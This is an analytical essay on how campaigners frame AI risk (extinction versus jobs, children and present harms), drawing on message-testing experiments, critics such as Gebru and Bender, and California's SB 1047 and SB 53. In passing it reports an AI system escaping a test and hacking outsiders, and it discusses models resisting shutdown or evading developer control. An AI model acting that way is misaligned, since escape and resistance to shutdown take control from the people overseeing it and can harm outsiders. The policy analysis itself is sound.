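The principle can also produce weaker messages than Soares would like. He dislikes the argument that even a very small chance of disaster deserves attention because the consequences would be so huge, and another commenter warned that people have learned to ignore such claims. But somebody who thinks the chance is one in a thousand can't honestly say much else. A commenter who leaned towards 25% felt he couldn't honestly demand a stop to building AI without specifying how to stop, because a badly designed halt might make things worse. If all these people spoke candidly, legislators would hear several different messages, some of which would not support a ban.

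The last worry is that a failed forecast will cost advocates their credibility. How much it should cost depends on the forecast. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, backed Coxon in September and put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%. Suppose a listener thinks it equally likely that the true chance is 10%, as Hubinger roughly believes, or zero, as a sceptic believes. If humanity survives the decade, her confidence in Hubinger's figure should fall from 50% to

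0.9 / (0.9 + 1) ≈ 47%

If he had said 95%, it should fall to 0.05 / (0.05 + 1), or about 5%. A forecast of 10% loses little when the disaster doesn't happen.

The book's title is even harder to prove wrong, since that would require somebody to build superintelligence and people to survive. But it can't earn its authors credit before superintelligence is built, or afterward if they are right, because everyone would be dead. Advocates can build a track record only by predicting nearer events, such as whether AI systems will start to resist being shut down.

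Softer messages can also damage credibility. Soares expects lawmakers to lose patience with an advocate who spends a year warning them about bioweapons and then tells them that everyone is going to die. However, the calculation above assumes that listeners remember the probability along with the prediction, and most will never hear the probability. For example, Queally's headline on Coxon's resignation included the claim that AI "Could Kill Us All" but no percentage.

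## The case for leading with jobs, children and other concrete harms

Some people who fear extinction from AI still think campaigners should lead with harms that voters can imagine in their own families, such as a lost job or a child who grows too attached to a chatbot. Trippenbach and colleagues, who work for the Seismic Foundation, the campaign agency Blue State and the think tank Centre for Future Generations, made a detailed case for this in November 2025. They take catastrophic risk seriously and want laws to reduce it. But they argue that years of prominent warnings about extinction haven't produced a public movement, and that repeating the warnings more widely won't produce one either.

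### Why talk of extinction might not move people

One of their three psychological reasons is that people avoid thinking about death. According to terror management theory, reminders of mortality make people defend their self-esteem and existing worldview, often by playing down or rejecting the message. A title like *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* might therefore catch people's attention and then lose it.

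People also underestimate exponential growth. Something that doubles every month grows about 4,000-fold in a year, and even highly educated people who know about this bias tend to guess too low. Many accounts of how AI could kill everyone rely on AI systems speeding up the development of better AI systems, so a listener who misjudges compounding may find the story far-fetched. But this is a weak reason to lead with jobs, because someone who underestimates how fast AI is improving should also underestimate how soon it could replace her at work.

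Finally, people engage more easily with information they can relate to themselves, which psychologists call the self-reference effect. Many parents have worried about a lonely teenager, but nobody has lived through an AI takeover. People also tend to judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind, so one widely reported tragedy can make a danger feel close.

Trippenbach and colleagues see signs of this in Google searches. Worldwide searches for "AI extinction" rose when the 2023 statement came out, but stayed very low. Searches for "AI regulation" were close to zero until late August 2025, when the press covered the suicide of a 16-year-old Californian who had been talking to a chatbot. The timing fits their argument, though they acknowledge that search data are volatile, and someone who searches for "AI regulation" doesn't necessarily support it.

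Nuclear war is an awkward case for this theory. It is at least as frightening as an AI takeover and almost as remote from daily life, yet they credit *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about a nuclear attack, with influencing public opinion and policy. They reply that viewers had seen pictures of Hiroshima, and that many had lived through the Second World War. That explains some of the difference, but more than half of Americans in 1983 were too young to remember the war, and few of the rest had seen a bombed city in person. The film apparently made the danger concrete enough for them, and a good account of an AI catastrophe might do the same.

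Trippenbach and colleagues also admit that they borrowed these theories from other fields and have no direct experimental evidence that the theories apply to AI.

### A test of 18 messages

Their own evidence comes from a MaxDiff, or best-worst, test. On 20 and 21 October 2025, 1,063 Americans compared 18 messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Each person answered 15 questions, each showing four randomly chosen messages. The test was meant to find which messages would make people most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting their representative. The paper also describes the task as picking the most and least "compelling" message, which isn't quite the same as picking the one most likely to make people act.

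Each person saw 60 messages in total, so each of the 18 came up about 3,500 times across the whole sample. A simple way to score a message is

score = (times picked as best − times picked as worst) / times shown

A message that people picked as best 1,200 times and as worst 500 times would score 0.2. One they picked equally often as best and worst would score zero.

Messages about jobs did best on average. Messages about children came next and were the most consistent, and those about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well. People picked messages on the other three themes as worst more often than as best, and existential risk came last overall. It was worst or second worst in most demographic groups and fourth out of six among people aged 18 to 24, which contradicts the claim in the paper's abstract that it came last in every group.

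MaxDiff scores only compare messages with each other, so a message with a low score may still have made people keener to act. Every question produces one best and one worst choice, so the scores for all 18 messages must average about zero. The test also didn't measure support for any policy.

Three messages may also represent a theme badly, and surveying more people wouldn't fix that. In one of the three mental-health messages, somebody describes AI as a good therapist until it made them "doubt what's even real anymore". People disliked this message so much that it pulled the whole theme below zero, while the other two averaged zero. A different writer might have produced three better messages about existential risk, or three worse ones about jobs. The team kept the messages similar in length, which helps. But it also had a campaign strategy to recommend, so it would be useful for someone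 who favours extinction messages to write the next set.

The jobs theme may also be less useful than its score suggests. In focus groups, people cared a lot about their jobs but rarely connected this to politics. They often thought it was up to them to retrain or protect their position. Someone who thinks this way might choose the jobs message in a survey but then retrain instead of calling their senator.

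A British trial had a similar result for extinction but not for jobs. *How to mobilize people on AI risk experimental message testing*, a funding proposal by the research group Social Change Lab on the website Manifund, describes a plan to show random groups different harms from AI and measure real actions such as signing a petition. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* (2026), an essay by a technology entrepreneur, reports results from the group's trial of 3,467 British adults that March. On an index of willingness to act, environmental harms scored 100, jobs 58, harms to relationships 38 and extinction 14.

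Extinction therefore came last in two countries under two different methods, which is better evidence than either test alone. But the harm that did best in Britain wasn't among the six American themes, so "concrete harms" may vary widely in how well they work. The index is also hard to interpret, since a score of 14 presumably doesn't mean that 14% of people acted. More than a quarter of participants signed a real petition for AI regulation, but the essay gives this figure for all participants combined, so we can't tell whether people who read about extinction signed less often.

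The essay also compares two real campaigns. About 300 people joined what it calls an extinction-risk march in London in February 2026, while a petition against a data centre in a small Pennsylvania town got over 1,800 signatures and stopped the project. Signing a petition is much easier than travelling to a march, which weakens the comparison. The march also wasn't only about extinction. According to *One year of PauseAI UK*, half of the marchers came with Pull the Plug, a group that campaigns on AI's existing harms.

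### What a speech about jobs changed

The evidence above doesn't show how a message about jobs affects people compared with no message. *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in October and early November 2024. Participants read one of three short speeches by a fictitious politician, or no speech.

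The pessimistic speech said that AI and automation would destroy jobs, lower wages and enrich "tech tycoons", and promised to protect workers. The optimistic one said that new jobs would appear and promised to promote the technology. A balanced speech mentioned both possibilities and made both promises. Participants then said whether politicians should intervene on automation and AI, and whether they would sign one of three Change.org petitions, whose texts matched the speeches. The table gives the difference from people who read no speech, in percentage points.

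| Speech | Wanted politicians to intervene | Willing to sign a petition |
|---|---|---|
| Pessimistic | +6.7 | +0.8 |
| Balanced | +4.0 | −3.5 |
| Optimistic | −2.6 | −3.0 |

The 0.8-point increase in the last column could easily be chance. So a gloomy speech about jobs raised demand for government action, which was already 64% among people who read no speech, but didn't detectably make people more willing to sign. It may have worked better on people over 65, whose willingness to sign rose by 6.7 points. In the American MaxDiff, people of that age with adult children also responded most strongly to messages about jobs and children. However, Battiston and colleagues looked at many subgroups, and some would show a difference by chance.

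Almost 43% of all participants said they would sign a petition, but only about 3% did, or roughly one in 15 of those who had said they would. Part of the gap may be because the link to the petition appeared only at the end of the survey. Even so, the gap is a good reason to be careful with any test in which people say which message would make them act, including the MaxDiff. The researchers couldn't match the real signatures to the speeches, so we don't know whether the pessimistic speech produced more of them.

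The effect on opinion didn't last, either. When the researchers surveyed 2,991 of the participants again about two months later, the groups no longer differed. A single speech isn't enough, but repeating the message many times, as a campaign would, might still work. People may also have firmer views about AI and jobs now than they did in 2024. The experiment had no speech about extinction, so it doesn't show whether one would have done better or worse.

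### Vivid stories and a real incident

If the trouble with extinction is that people can't picture it, a story might help. *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* reports an experiment that Tabi Ward led for her honours thesis, with 1,794 people from the United States, Britain and Australia. Each person read one story about a harm from AI, such as biased facial recognition, deepfakes, harmful chatbots or AI-designed chemical weapons. Some read a version about one identifiable victim, and others read one with statistics on the scale of the problem.

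All the stories increased concern about AI, and those with an identifiable victim increased it slightly more (regression coefficient 0.06, standard error 0.03). Participants found the stories about individuals more vivid, and vividness statistically accounted for nearly all of the difference. How controllable they thought the risk was accounted for almost none of it. But the researchers measured vividness without varying it separately, so something else about the individual stories could have caused both the vividness and the concern. They also measured only concern, not support for regulation, which may not have increased.

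Vivid stories don't always work. Trippenbach and colleagues found that plain statements about risks to jobs and children did better than storytelling, and the message about the AI therapist did especially badly. The two studies measured different things, but together they suggest that advocates should test a story before relying on it.

The most compelling story in Ward's experiment was about a victim of a nerve agent that an AI had designed. It was also the only one about a hypothetical future event; the others came from news reports. So people can find a danger vivid even if it isn't happening now and doesn't involve jobs or children. Extinction is harder to make vivid, because it has no survivors and one named victim hardly conveys its scale. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of the post doubted that the finding applied to extinction at all, and thought very specific scenarios seemed to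 backfire.

The dial tests that Engagious held in July and August 2026 suggest a way round this. The script began with harms people already worried about, such as lost jobs and harm to children, which Engagious expected to give the speaker enough credibility to introduce catastrophic risks. The first round used warnings from the heads of AI companies, which worked fairly well with liberals but not with conservatives. The second round replaced them with an incident in which an AI system escaped from a test and hacked outsiders. This was new to most participants and horrified many, and future dangers that had sounded like scaremongering now seemed plausible to them.

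Opening with jobs and children was apparently not enough to make conservatives take catastrophe seriously. A concrete example of AI getting out of control did help, and that example is much closer to the extinction argument than to an argument about unemployment. Advocates may therefore gain more by finding evidence that people can picture than by switching the subject to jobs or children.

80,000 Hours' *'Warning shots' for AI* credits the incident with prompting questions from Congress, an industry pledge and Senator Sanders's bill to ban superintelligence.

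Engagious's participants supported the script's policies whether or not they worried about future catastrophe. These policies included government testing of AI systems, mandatory incident reporting, a "kill switch" for crises and tighter controls on chip exports. Conservatives preferred specific measures like these to "more regulation" in general. Advocates of such policies may not need to persuade anybody about extinction. But none of the policies would stop companies from building more powerful AI, so the results don't show that people would accept such a ban without fearing extinction.

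These are impressions from a few focus groups, and a participant who agrees in front of a moderator might think differently after a week of opposing advertisements.

### Whether concern about jobs leads beyond jobs

Concern about jobs may lead only to policies about jobs. If voters worried about unemployment persuaded Congress to tax robots and pay for retraining, AI companies could still build more powerful models, and any risk of extinction would remain.

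Soares, in *Isn’t it smarter to avoid talking about extinction?*, accepts that the issues overlap somewhat but objects that the remedies for superintelligence differ from those for deepfakes, and even from those for bioterrorism. He thinks it extremely unlikely that the world will stumble into an adequate response to superintelligence while discussing something else. He has watched people in policy promote smaller problems for years without, as far as he can tell, achieving anything that would prevent superintelligence. He also doubts that there is time to start voters on familiar problems and lead them gradually to this one.

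The experiment in three countries shows how far apart the remedies can be. Battiston and colleagues offered participants nine policies, including a tax on robots, a minimum wage, higher unemployment benefits and job training. The closest to AI safety was "stronger regulations on AI and social media", which they explained in terms of privacy, data collection and face recognition. None of the nine would have required testing whether an AI system was dangerous. The researchers chose the list, so participants might well have supported such tests if offered them. But a politician who wants to act on jobs would probably choose from a similar list.

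Trippenbach and colleagues reply that some remedies for everyday harms would also help against catastrophe. After a chatbot is involved in a child's suicide, legislators might require companies to test their systems before release, submit to independent audits and accept liability for harm. Those rules could later cover more dangerous systems. Trippenbach and colleagues compare this to how worries about air quality, wildlife and energy grew into a single political cause, "the environment".

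Leading with concrete harms should work better for some harms than for others. Harm to children from chatbots leads fairly naturally to testing, audits and liability, because the cause is a faulty product. A model that replaces accountants may be working as intended, and a safety test wouldn't save their jobs. So leading with jobs, the highest-scoring theme in the MaxDiff, may do less for AI safety than leading with children, which came second.

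*Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* offers Britain's Online Safety Act as a precedent. The death of a teenager, Molly Russell, drew attention to harmful content on Instagram, and the resulting law went well beyond that, giving platforms a range of duties and letting the regulator, Ofcom, extend its codes without new legislation. The government has since extended the act to AI chatbots. But these additions concern what people encounter online, and testing whether a model could escape its developers' control would be a much larger step. The essay itself calls the link from narrow harms to the governance of the most powerful AI "unproven".

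California's record is also ambiguous. In 2025 its legislature regulated companion chatbots and, in the same session, passed a law requiring the largest AI developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks. Legislators can evidently deal with both subjects, but these were separate bills, so we can't assume that concern about chatbots helped to pass the catastrophic-risk law.

Trippenbach and colleagues accept that a campaign could stall at something like age limits for chatbots, which would calm the public without making powerful AI safer. They say campaigners would have to present each harm as evidence that AI needs broader regulation. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* argues that fears about job loss, cyberattacks and surveillance are already connected to fears about losing control. One such fear is gradual disempowerment, in which people slowly lose influence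 as AI takes over more of the economy and government. On that view, a speaker who begins with jobs is describing an early stage of the larger danger.

The senator also doesn't have to hide her fear of extinction. She could introduce her shutdown bill by describing the AI system that hacked outsiders, ask what would have happened if nobody had been able to turn it off, and then say she fears a later system could kill everyone. Soares's complaint about honesty wouldn't apply to that speech, though it would apply if that fear were her main reason for the bill and she always left it out. Engagious recommends a similar order, and its script includes the possibility that AI by itself could threaten humans.

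The best choice may also depend on the audience. The essay on first sentences praises ControlAI's work with British parliamentarians and objects only to using extinction to build public pressure. One commenter on the essay thought extinction risk was "massively overblown" and refused to join a movement devoted to it, but would join one about already visible harms. A campaign on concrete harms could recruit people like that, who might well support mandatory testing but would have little reason to support MIRI's treaty.

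## The case that extinction talk draws attention from present harms

Trippenbach and colleagues want campaigners to lead with jobs and children because they expect those messages to work better. Other critics object to extinction talk even when it works. They think it benefits AI companies by making people worry about a speculative danger and neglect those AI is already harming.

The objection became prominent in 2023. That March the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with existential risk, published an open letter asking for a six-month pause in training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time. Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who used to work at Google, Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, and their colleagues replied within days in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* (2023). They complained that the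 letter focused on imaginary "powerful digital minds" and ignored how companies were already exploiting workers, taking other people's data, flooding the world with synthetic media and concentrating power in a few hands. They argued that talk of digital minds hides who is responsible: "Accountability properly lies not with the artifacts but with their builders." They wanted laws that would make companies disclose their training data and answer for what their systems produce.

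In June the editors of the journal Nature published an editorial titled "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". They called warnings about existential risk "fearmongering narratives" and compared them to a magician's sleight of hand. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) identifies two main complaints in the editorial. One is that the idea of an all-powerful machine encourages countries to race to build it, which brings investment to technology firms and weakens the case for regulating them. The other is that a small group of executives and technologists dominates the debate.

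Bender and Alex Hanna, who works at Gebru's research institute, listed the neglected harms in Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*. Their list includes wrongful arrests, surveillance, deepfake pornography, discrimination in housing and health care, and wage theft by software that manages workers.

The critics make three claims about extinction talk: it reduces the public's interest in present harms, it reduces policymakers' interest in them, and it benefits AI companies. Each could be true without the others.

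### How likely a disaster has to be

The best-known reply to Nature came from the philosopher Huw Price, a former academic director of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. In *Big bang, low bar*, Price (2024) argues that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before we can safely ignore it. His main example is the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986, killing its crew of seven. Engineers had warned that cold weather could make its seals fail, but managers overruled them. NASA's management was aiming for a 1 in 100,000 risk of catastrophic failure, while engineers put the actual risk at about 1 in 100.

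Price suggests a much stricter standard for a technology that might kill everyone. Commercial airlines have roughly one serious accident per 10 million flights, and he treats that as a crude upper limit on the acceptable risk. Even a 1-in-10-million chance of killing 8.2 billion people amounts to 820 expected deaths. So it takes extraordinary confidence to set the danger aside, but only a non-negligible risk to justify discussing it. Price thinks Nature's editors couldn't possibly have had the expertise to justify such confidence.

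Price considers two objections. The first is that nobody has solid statistics on AI catastrophe. He replies that nobody had run large trials of the shuttle either, and that people who manage risks often have to rely on expert judgement. The second, known as Pascal's mugging, is that if tiny probabilities matter, anyone can demand our attention by describing a terrible enough outcome. Price accepts that this is a real problem in general but says it doesn't apply here, because the probabilities experts give for an AI disaster are far from tiny.

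Price makes a good case for discussing extinction, but his principle doesn't settle how much time it should get when other dangers also need attention. A day after the Center for AI Safety released its statement, *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023) objected that a global priority has to be urgent as well as important, and that in 2023 the pandemic and the threat of nuclear war over Ukraine plainly were. It added that if the company heads who signed the statement believed that current systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone, they should shut down their data centres at once. A signatory could answer that a danger ten years away is already urgent if preparing for it takes ten years.

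Critics can also dispute who counts as an expert. In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, Ball thinks journalists covering the warnings of September 2026 assumed that the people who build AI must know best. He quotes Bender's complaint about "how expertise is being constructed in this news cycle". In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, Marcus (2026) is more generous to Jacob Coxon, whose resignation from Anthropic set off the coverage. Marcus thinks Coxon could testify to what people at OpenAI and Anthropic believe. He also thinks some of Coxon's claims were speculative or outside his expertise, and that the media rarely made the distinction.

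Price also replies that people can care about both kinds of risk. *Nature and the Machines* (Price and Connelly, 2023), an earlier version of his paper, calls it absurd to assume that they can't. It adds that the two kinds of risk are connected. If addictive algorithms are worsening a mental health crisis, for instance, society will find it harder to deal with every other threat. An experiment can test whether worrying about extinction makes people worry less about present harms.

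### What 10,800 people thought after reading the headlines

Hoes and Gilardi (2025) report three such experiments in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They preregistered all three, recording their hypotheses before collecting the data. The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 American participants. The second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans. All participants came from Prolific, a paid survey platform.

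Some participants read five headlines with their opening lines, and the rest read nothing. One group's headlines were about threats to humanity's existence, another's about immediate dangers, and a third's about AI's benefits. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the groups' texts would differ in content but not in tone.

Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing existential and immediate harms. In the second and third studies, they also rated how likely each harm was within ten years and how significant its impact would be. The table shows how the existential headlines changed these ratings. The P-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least that large if the headlines had no effect, adjusted for the number of hypotheses tested.

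| Rating | Study | Scale | Change | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harms | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harms | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harms | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
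| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harms | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The existential headlines made people think AI somewhat more capable of causing catastrophe. Six of the seven changes in ratings for immediate harms, shown in the table's lower rows, are increases, whereas distraction should have lowered the ratings. Most of these increases are small enough to be chance, though the one in the first study isn't. Alarming headlines may make people slightly warier of AI in general.

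The exception is the drop of 0.42 points in the second study, which supports the critics more than any other result. People who have just read about the end of humanity might well find a biased hiring system less significant. The adjusted P-value is just above the usual threshold of 0.05. But the third study, which was larger and which the researchers ran partly to check the earlier results, found a small increase. Its figures imply a 95% confidence interval from about −0.2 to +0.4 points, which makes a drop as large as 0.42 unlikely.

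Immediate harms also worried people more to begin with. In the third study, participants in every group thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and that immediate harms were more likely. But they rated the two kinds of harm about equally for impact. Hardly anyone can believe that human extinction would matter only as much as job losses, so participants may not have been picturing everyone's death when they answered.

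Hoes and Gilardi have good evidence that reading a few headlines about extinction doesn't make people dismiss present harms. But the critics' complaint is about attention, which is more limited than concern. A participant could rate every danger eight out of ten, but a voter who phones her senator will probably raise only one or two. In the test of messages on jobs and children, people had to choose between subjects, and a similar test before and after the headlines would come closer to measuring distraction. Participants also read the headlines only once. Months of news about extinction might change which problems they think of first, or they might get bored and stop noticing it. Hoes was suitably careful in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, saying that discussing long-term risks doesn't "automatically" come at the expense of present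 ones.

### Newspapers, hearings and grants

Even if voters can worry about both extinction and present harms, newspapers have limited front-page space and committees can hold only so many hearings. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research, accepts that Hoes and Gilardi's results count against a simple theory that extinction talk distracts individuals, but says they leave open how it affects institutional agendas, funding and regulators' attention.

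Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, analysed English-language news published in 27 countries between January 2022 and October 2024. They used an AI model to extract 47,731 negative effects of AI from 16,312 articles, and sorted the effects into six categories. Societal risks were the most common, followed by legal and rights-related risks. Existential risks came fifth, ahead of only environmental risks.

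So extinction did not dominate the news in those years, which included the pause letter and the extinction statement. But such a count gives a passing mention the same weight as an article's main subject, and it can't show whether stories about extinction replaced other stories. The data also end almost two years before the warnings of September 2026, when the balance may have been very different.

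In a legislature, the effect on present harms depends on whether talk of extinction takes time from other AI issues or increases the total time spent on AI. Suppose a committee holds ten hearings a year on AI, all about present harms. After a wave of warnings it holds 20, of which 12 are about catastrophe. That leaves eight on present harms, two fewer than before, and the critics are right. If it holds 25 instead, with the same 12 on catastrophe, 13 are on present harms, three more than before, even though their share has fallen from 100% to 52%. An advocate for workers might still mind the smaller share if it makes her issue look minor.

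Legislatures have sometimes dealt with present and future harms together, as California did when it regulated companion chatbots and catastrophic risks in the same session. *Tech CEOs' Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI* (Lennard, 2026) gives examples of resistance to present harms, including bans on AI in classrooms and mass opposition to data centres. This resistance was already under way when the September warnings came, so earlier extinction talk had not prevented it.

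Bender and Hanna nevertheless see distraction in how politicians responded when voters in many places rejected data centres in November 2026. The description of their podcast episode *Don't Drink the BAAJA Blast* (Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000, 2026) complains that leading Democrats took the votes as a reason to work more closely with the technology industry and with "AI safety" groups. If that's right, the response was about something other than what voters had objected to.

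The AI Policy Institute's poll on local data centres gives this complaint some support. Fewer voters wanted to ban the centres when they came with AI guardrails, so promises about AI safety might weaken resistance to a present harm without reducing the harm. But voters may have thought the guardrails made the noise worth accepting, and the question didn't mention extinction.

Whether extinction talk diverts research funding also depends on what funders would otherwise have supported. A donor who gives $10 million to study how AI might escape human control takes money from research on discrimination only if she would have funded that instead. A company with a fixed safety budget may have to choose between the two. Researchers could follow the same funders over time to see whether their grants for work on present harms fell as their grants for work on extinction rose.

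### Whether AI companies gain

Gebru thinks the heads of AI companies talk about extinction to present themselves as the only people fit to control a dangerous technology. In an interview with Duran (2026), *The real danger of AI (w/ Timnit Gebru)*, she described their message as a promise of utopia if "the good guys" are in charge and a threat of apocalypse if they aren't. She connected the warnings to the defence contracts companies wanted and to the share offerings OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing. But she also said companies were using the warnings as an excuse not to sell shares. Her theory is hard to test if the warnings can explain both a share offering and the lack of one.

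Frightening stories can make a product look impressive. Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026) discusses an alarming story about GPT-4 in OpenAI's system card, a document that describes a model's training and failures. OpenAI left out the human prompts and interventions that had helped produce the behaviour it described. The article suggests that companies make their products sound scarier than they are because it is "the best advertising money can't buy".

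It's much harder to show that warnings about extinction have attracted investment. Swoboda and colleagues note that funding for generative AI grew almost eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, but they find no evidence that talk of existential risk caused this. ChatGPT's success is a simpler explanation for both the money and the worry. Swoboda's co-author Risto Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter, so the group is not neutral, but it is probably right on this point.

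In September 2026 the warnings seem to have hurt the companies. Lennard suspects that executives spoke up because the public was turning against AI's existing harms, but she acknowledges that AI stocks had fallen during the alarm. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) points out that a company that predicts vastly more powerful AI invites the obvious question, "Then why are you racing to build it?" In Hou and colleagues' experiment, people also thought worse of AI's effect on society after reading about severe harms. Such warnings could still appeal to investors or generals even if they put off voters.

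Companies might also gain by getting the rules they want. In Democracy Now!'s *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight* (2026), Gebru argues that executives market their systems as superintelligent and lobby for self-regulation so that courts won't hold them liable under existing law. She calls this regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it. As an example, Hanna and Bender cite the "toothless" voluntary commitments that AI companies made to President Biden in 2023.

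Whether a warning helps companies in this way probably depends on the policy that comes with it. The 2023 extinction statement proposed no policy, so the company heads who signed it committed to very little. Sanders's bill is also based on the danger of superintelligence, but it would ban what these companies are trying to build and send violators to prison. Current Affairs' *If You Think Your Product Could Wipe Out Humanity, It Shouldn’t Exist* also uses the warnings against the industry, asking why private companies should have so much power over the human future.

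A politician who talks about extinction can therefore answer part of Gebru's objection by proposing binding duties for AI companies. The senator's shutdown bill would impose such duties, and her speech could say that the companies, not their software, are responsible if the off switch fails. Workers whose employers use AI to underpay them would still need a different bill.

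## The case for official language: safety, security and catastrophic risk

California and New York have passed binding rules for developers of the most powerful AI models, and neither state's definition of the harm to prevent includes the word "extinction". Some advocates conclude that a proposal does best in the language that legislatures, agencies and courts already use.

A legislator can vote to prevent mass casualties without taking a position on whether AI will end the human race. An agency that already protects power stations from hackers can take on a new duty as "security", but no agency has a department for human survival. Even ControlAI, which campaigns openly on extinction, based the definition in its British bill on national security.

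### How the laws define a disaster

California's legislature passed SB 1047 in 2024, but Governor Newsom vetoed it. A year later he signed a successor, SB 53. In between, New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act. The table shows how large a harm must be to count under each bill as first passed.

| Bill | Key term | Deaths or serious injuries | Damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (2024, vetoed) | Critical harm | "Mass casualties" | At least $500 million |
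| RAISE Act (June 2025) | Critical harm | 100 people or more | At least $1 billion |
| SB 53 (September 2025) | Catastrophic risk | More than 50 people | More than $1 billion |

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 on condition of amendments that brought it close to California's law and adopted that law's term "catastrophic risk".

Wharton's *SB 53* describes that term as a phrase from AI governance circles. Legislators therefore borrowed a milder term from people worried about AI, not from older statutes, and attached numbers to it.

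A law needs numbers so that people can apply it. A company's lawyers must work out in advance whether a model falls under the law, and a prosecutor may later have to prove that it did. Both can count deaths, dollars and computing operations. SB 53, for example, applies only to models whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations. But there are no past human extinctions from which to estimate the risk of one, and no court would exist afterward to hear a case.

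Numbers don't remove the need for judgement, though. The California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025) covers a "foreseeable and material risk" that a model will "materially contribute" to the harm, and lawyers can argue about each of those words. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* points out that New York's original bill was narrower, because the harm had to be a "probable consequence" of what the developer did. That difference matters a great deal for extinction. If a developer believed its next model had a 10% chance of killing everyone, most people would call that a material risk, but extinction would not be a probable consequence.

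SB 53 does not name extinction, but it covers harm that kills more than 50 people, which includes extinction. The harm must arise in one of a few ways, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon, committing serious crimes without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's control. Yudkowsky and Soares expect extinction to happen in the last of these ways, so the law covers their central fear even though it uses the official vocabulary.

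But the definition requires the harm to come from a single incident, which excludes a gradual loss of human influence over the economy and government. The law firm Goodwin (2025) notes that the definition also excludes lawful activity by the federal government, and therefore many possible military disasters.

The low threshold also has a drawback for anyone who mainly fears extinction. A company might satisfy the law with a plan for disasters that kill a few hundred people, but still have nothing that would work against a system far more capable than its staff. This resembles Soares's complaint that soft language lets people agree to too little.

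### Why one California bill became law and the other didn't

Careful wording alone does not explain SB 53's success, because SB 1047 was carefully worded too. SB 1047's full title was the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act, and its supporters' website, *What does SB 1047 do and why is it needed?*, described the bill's duties as "basic precautions".

The bill's sponsors also changed its key term. An analysis for the California Senate Judiciary Committee shows that an early version required developers to rule out a "hazardous capability", while the version that passed referred to "critical harm". Fortune (2024) reported that the Assembly approved it by 41 votes to 9, so the wording evidently didn't frighten most legislators. The governor vetoed the bill despite its official tone.

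What the two bills would have made companies do differed much more than their vocabulary:

| | SB 1047 | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Main duty | Take reasonable care to prevent critical harm, and release no model that poses an unreasonable risk of it | Publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, and follow it |
| Ability to shut a model down | Required | Not required |
| Independent audits | Required | Not required |
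| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | 72 hours | 15 days in most cases |
| New state board for frontier models | Yes | No |

The shutdown requirement is the same duty as in the senator's imaginary bill. A mid-2025 version of SB 53 asked developers only to disclose whether they could shut down a model in a crisis, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly. California therefore gave up on requiring an off switch, even though the idea is popular with voters and the requirement was written in bland language.

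SB 53's wording became blander as legislators weakened the bill. According to a later California State Assembly analysis, they renamed "safety and security protocols" as "frontier AI frameworks". The same round of amendments added exemptions and simplified what companies had to disclose. To show that the new name won votes, one would have to separate its effect from that of the weaker requirements.

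One change, however, broadened the law. MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* describes an earlier draft of SB 53 in which a disaster had to kill or seriously injure more than 100 people. The final law lowered the threshold to more than 50, so it covers more disasters even though it requires less of developers.

Newsom hardly mentioned vocabulary when he explained the veto. He agreed that California shouldn't wait for a catastrophe before acting, but objected that SB 1047 singled out the largest and most expensive models, whether or not anyone used them in risky settings, and could give the public a false sense of security. The objection to singling out the largest models can't be the whole explanation either, because he signed SB 53, which does the same.

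He had other reasons to prefer the second bill. After the veto he convened a group of experts on AI policy, and the AI Safety Newsletter's *California's SB-53 Passes the Legislature* describes SB 53 as an attempt to write their recommendations into law. A bill based on advice a governor asked for is much easier for him to sign. Anthropic endorsed SB 53, while OpenAI, Google and Meta had opposed SB 1047. CalMatters' *Require AI to test for 'catastrophic' risk* also lists a large trade union and a state oversight commission among SB 53's supporters.

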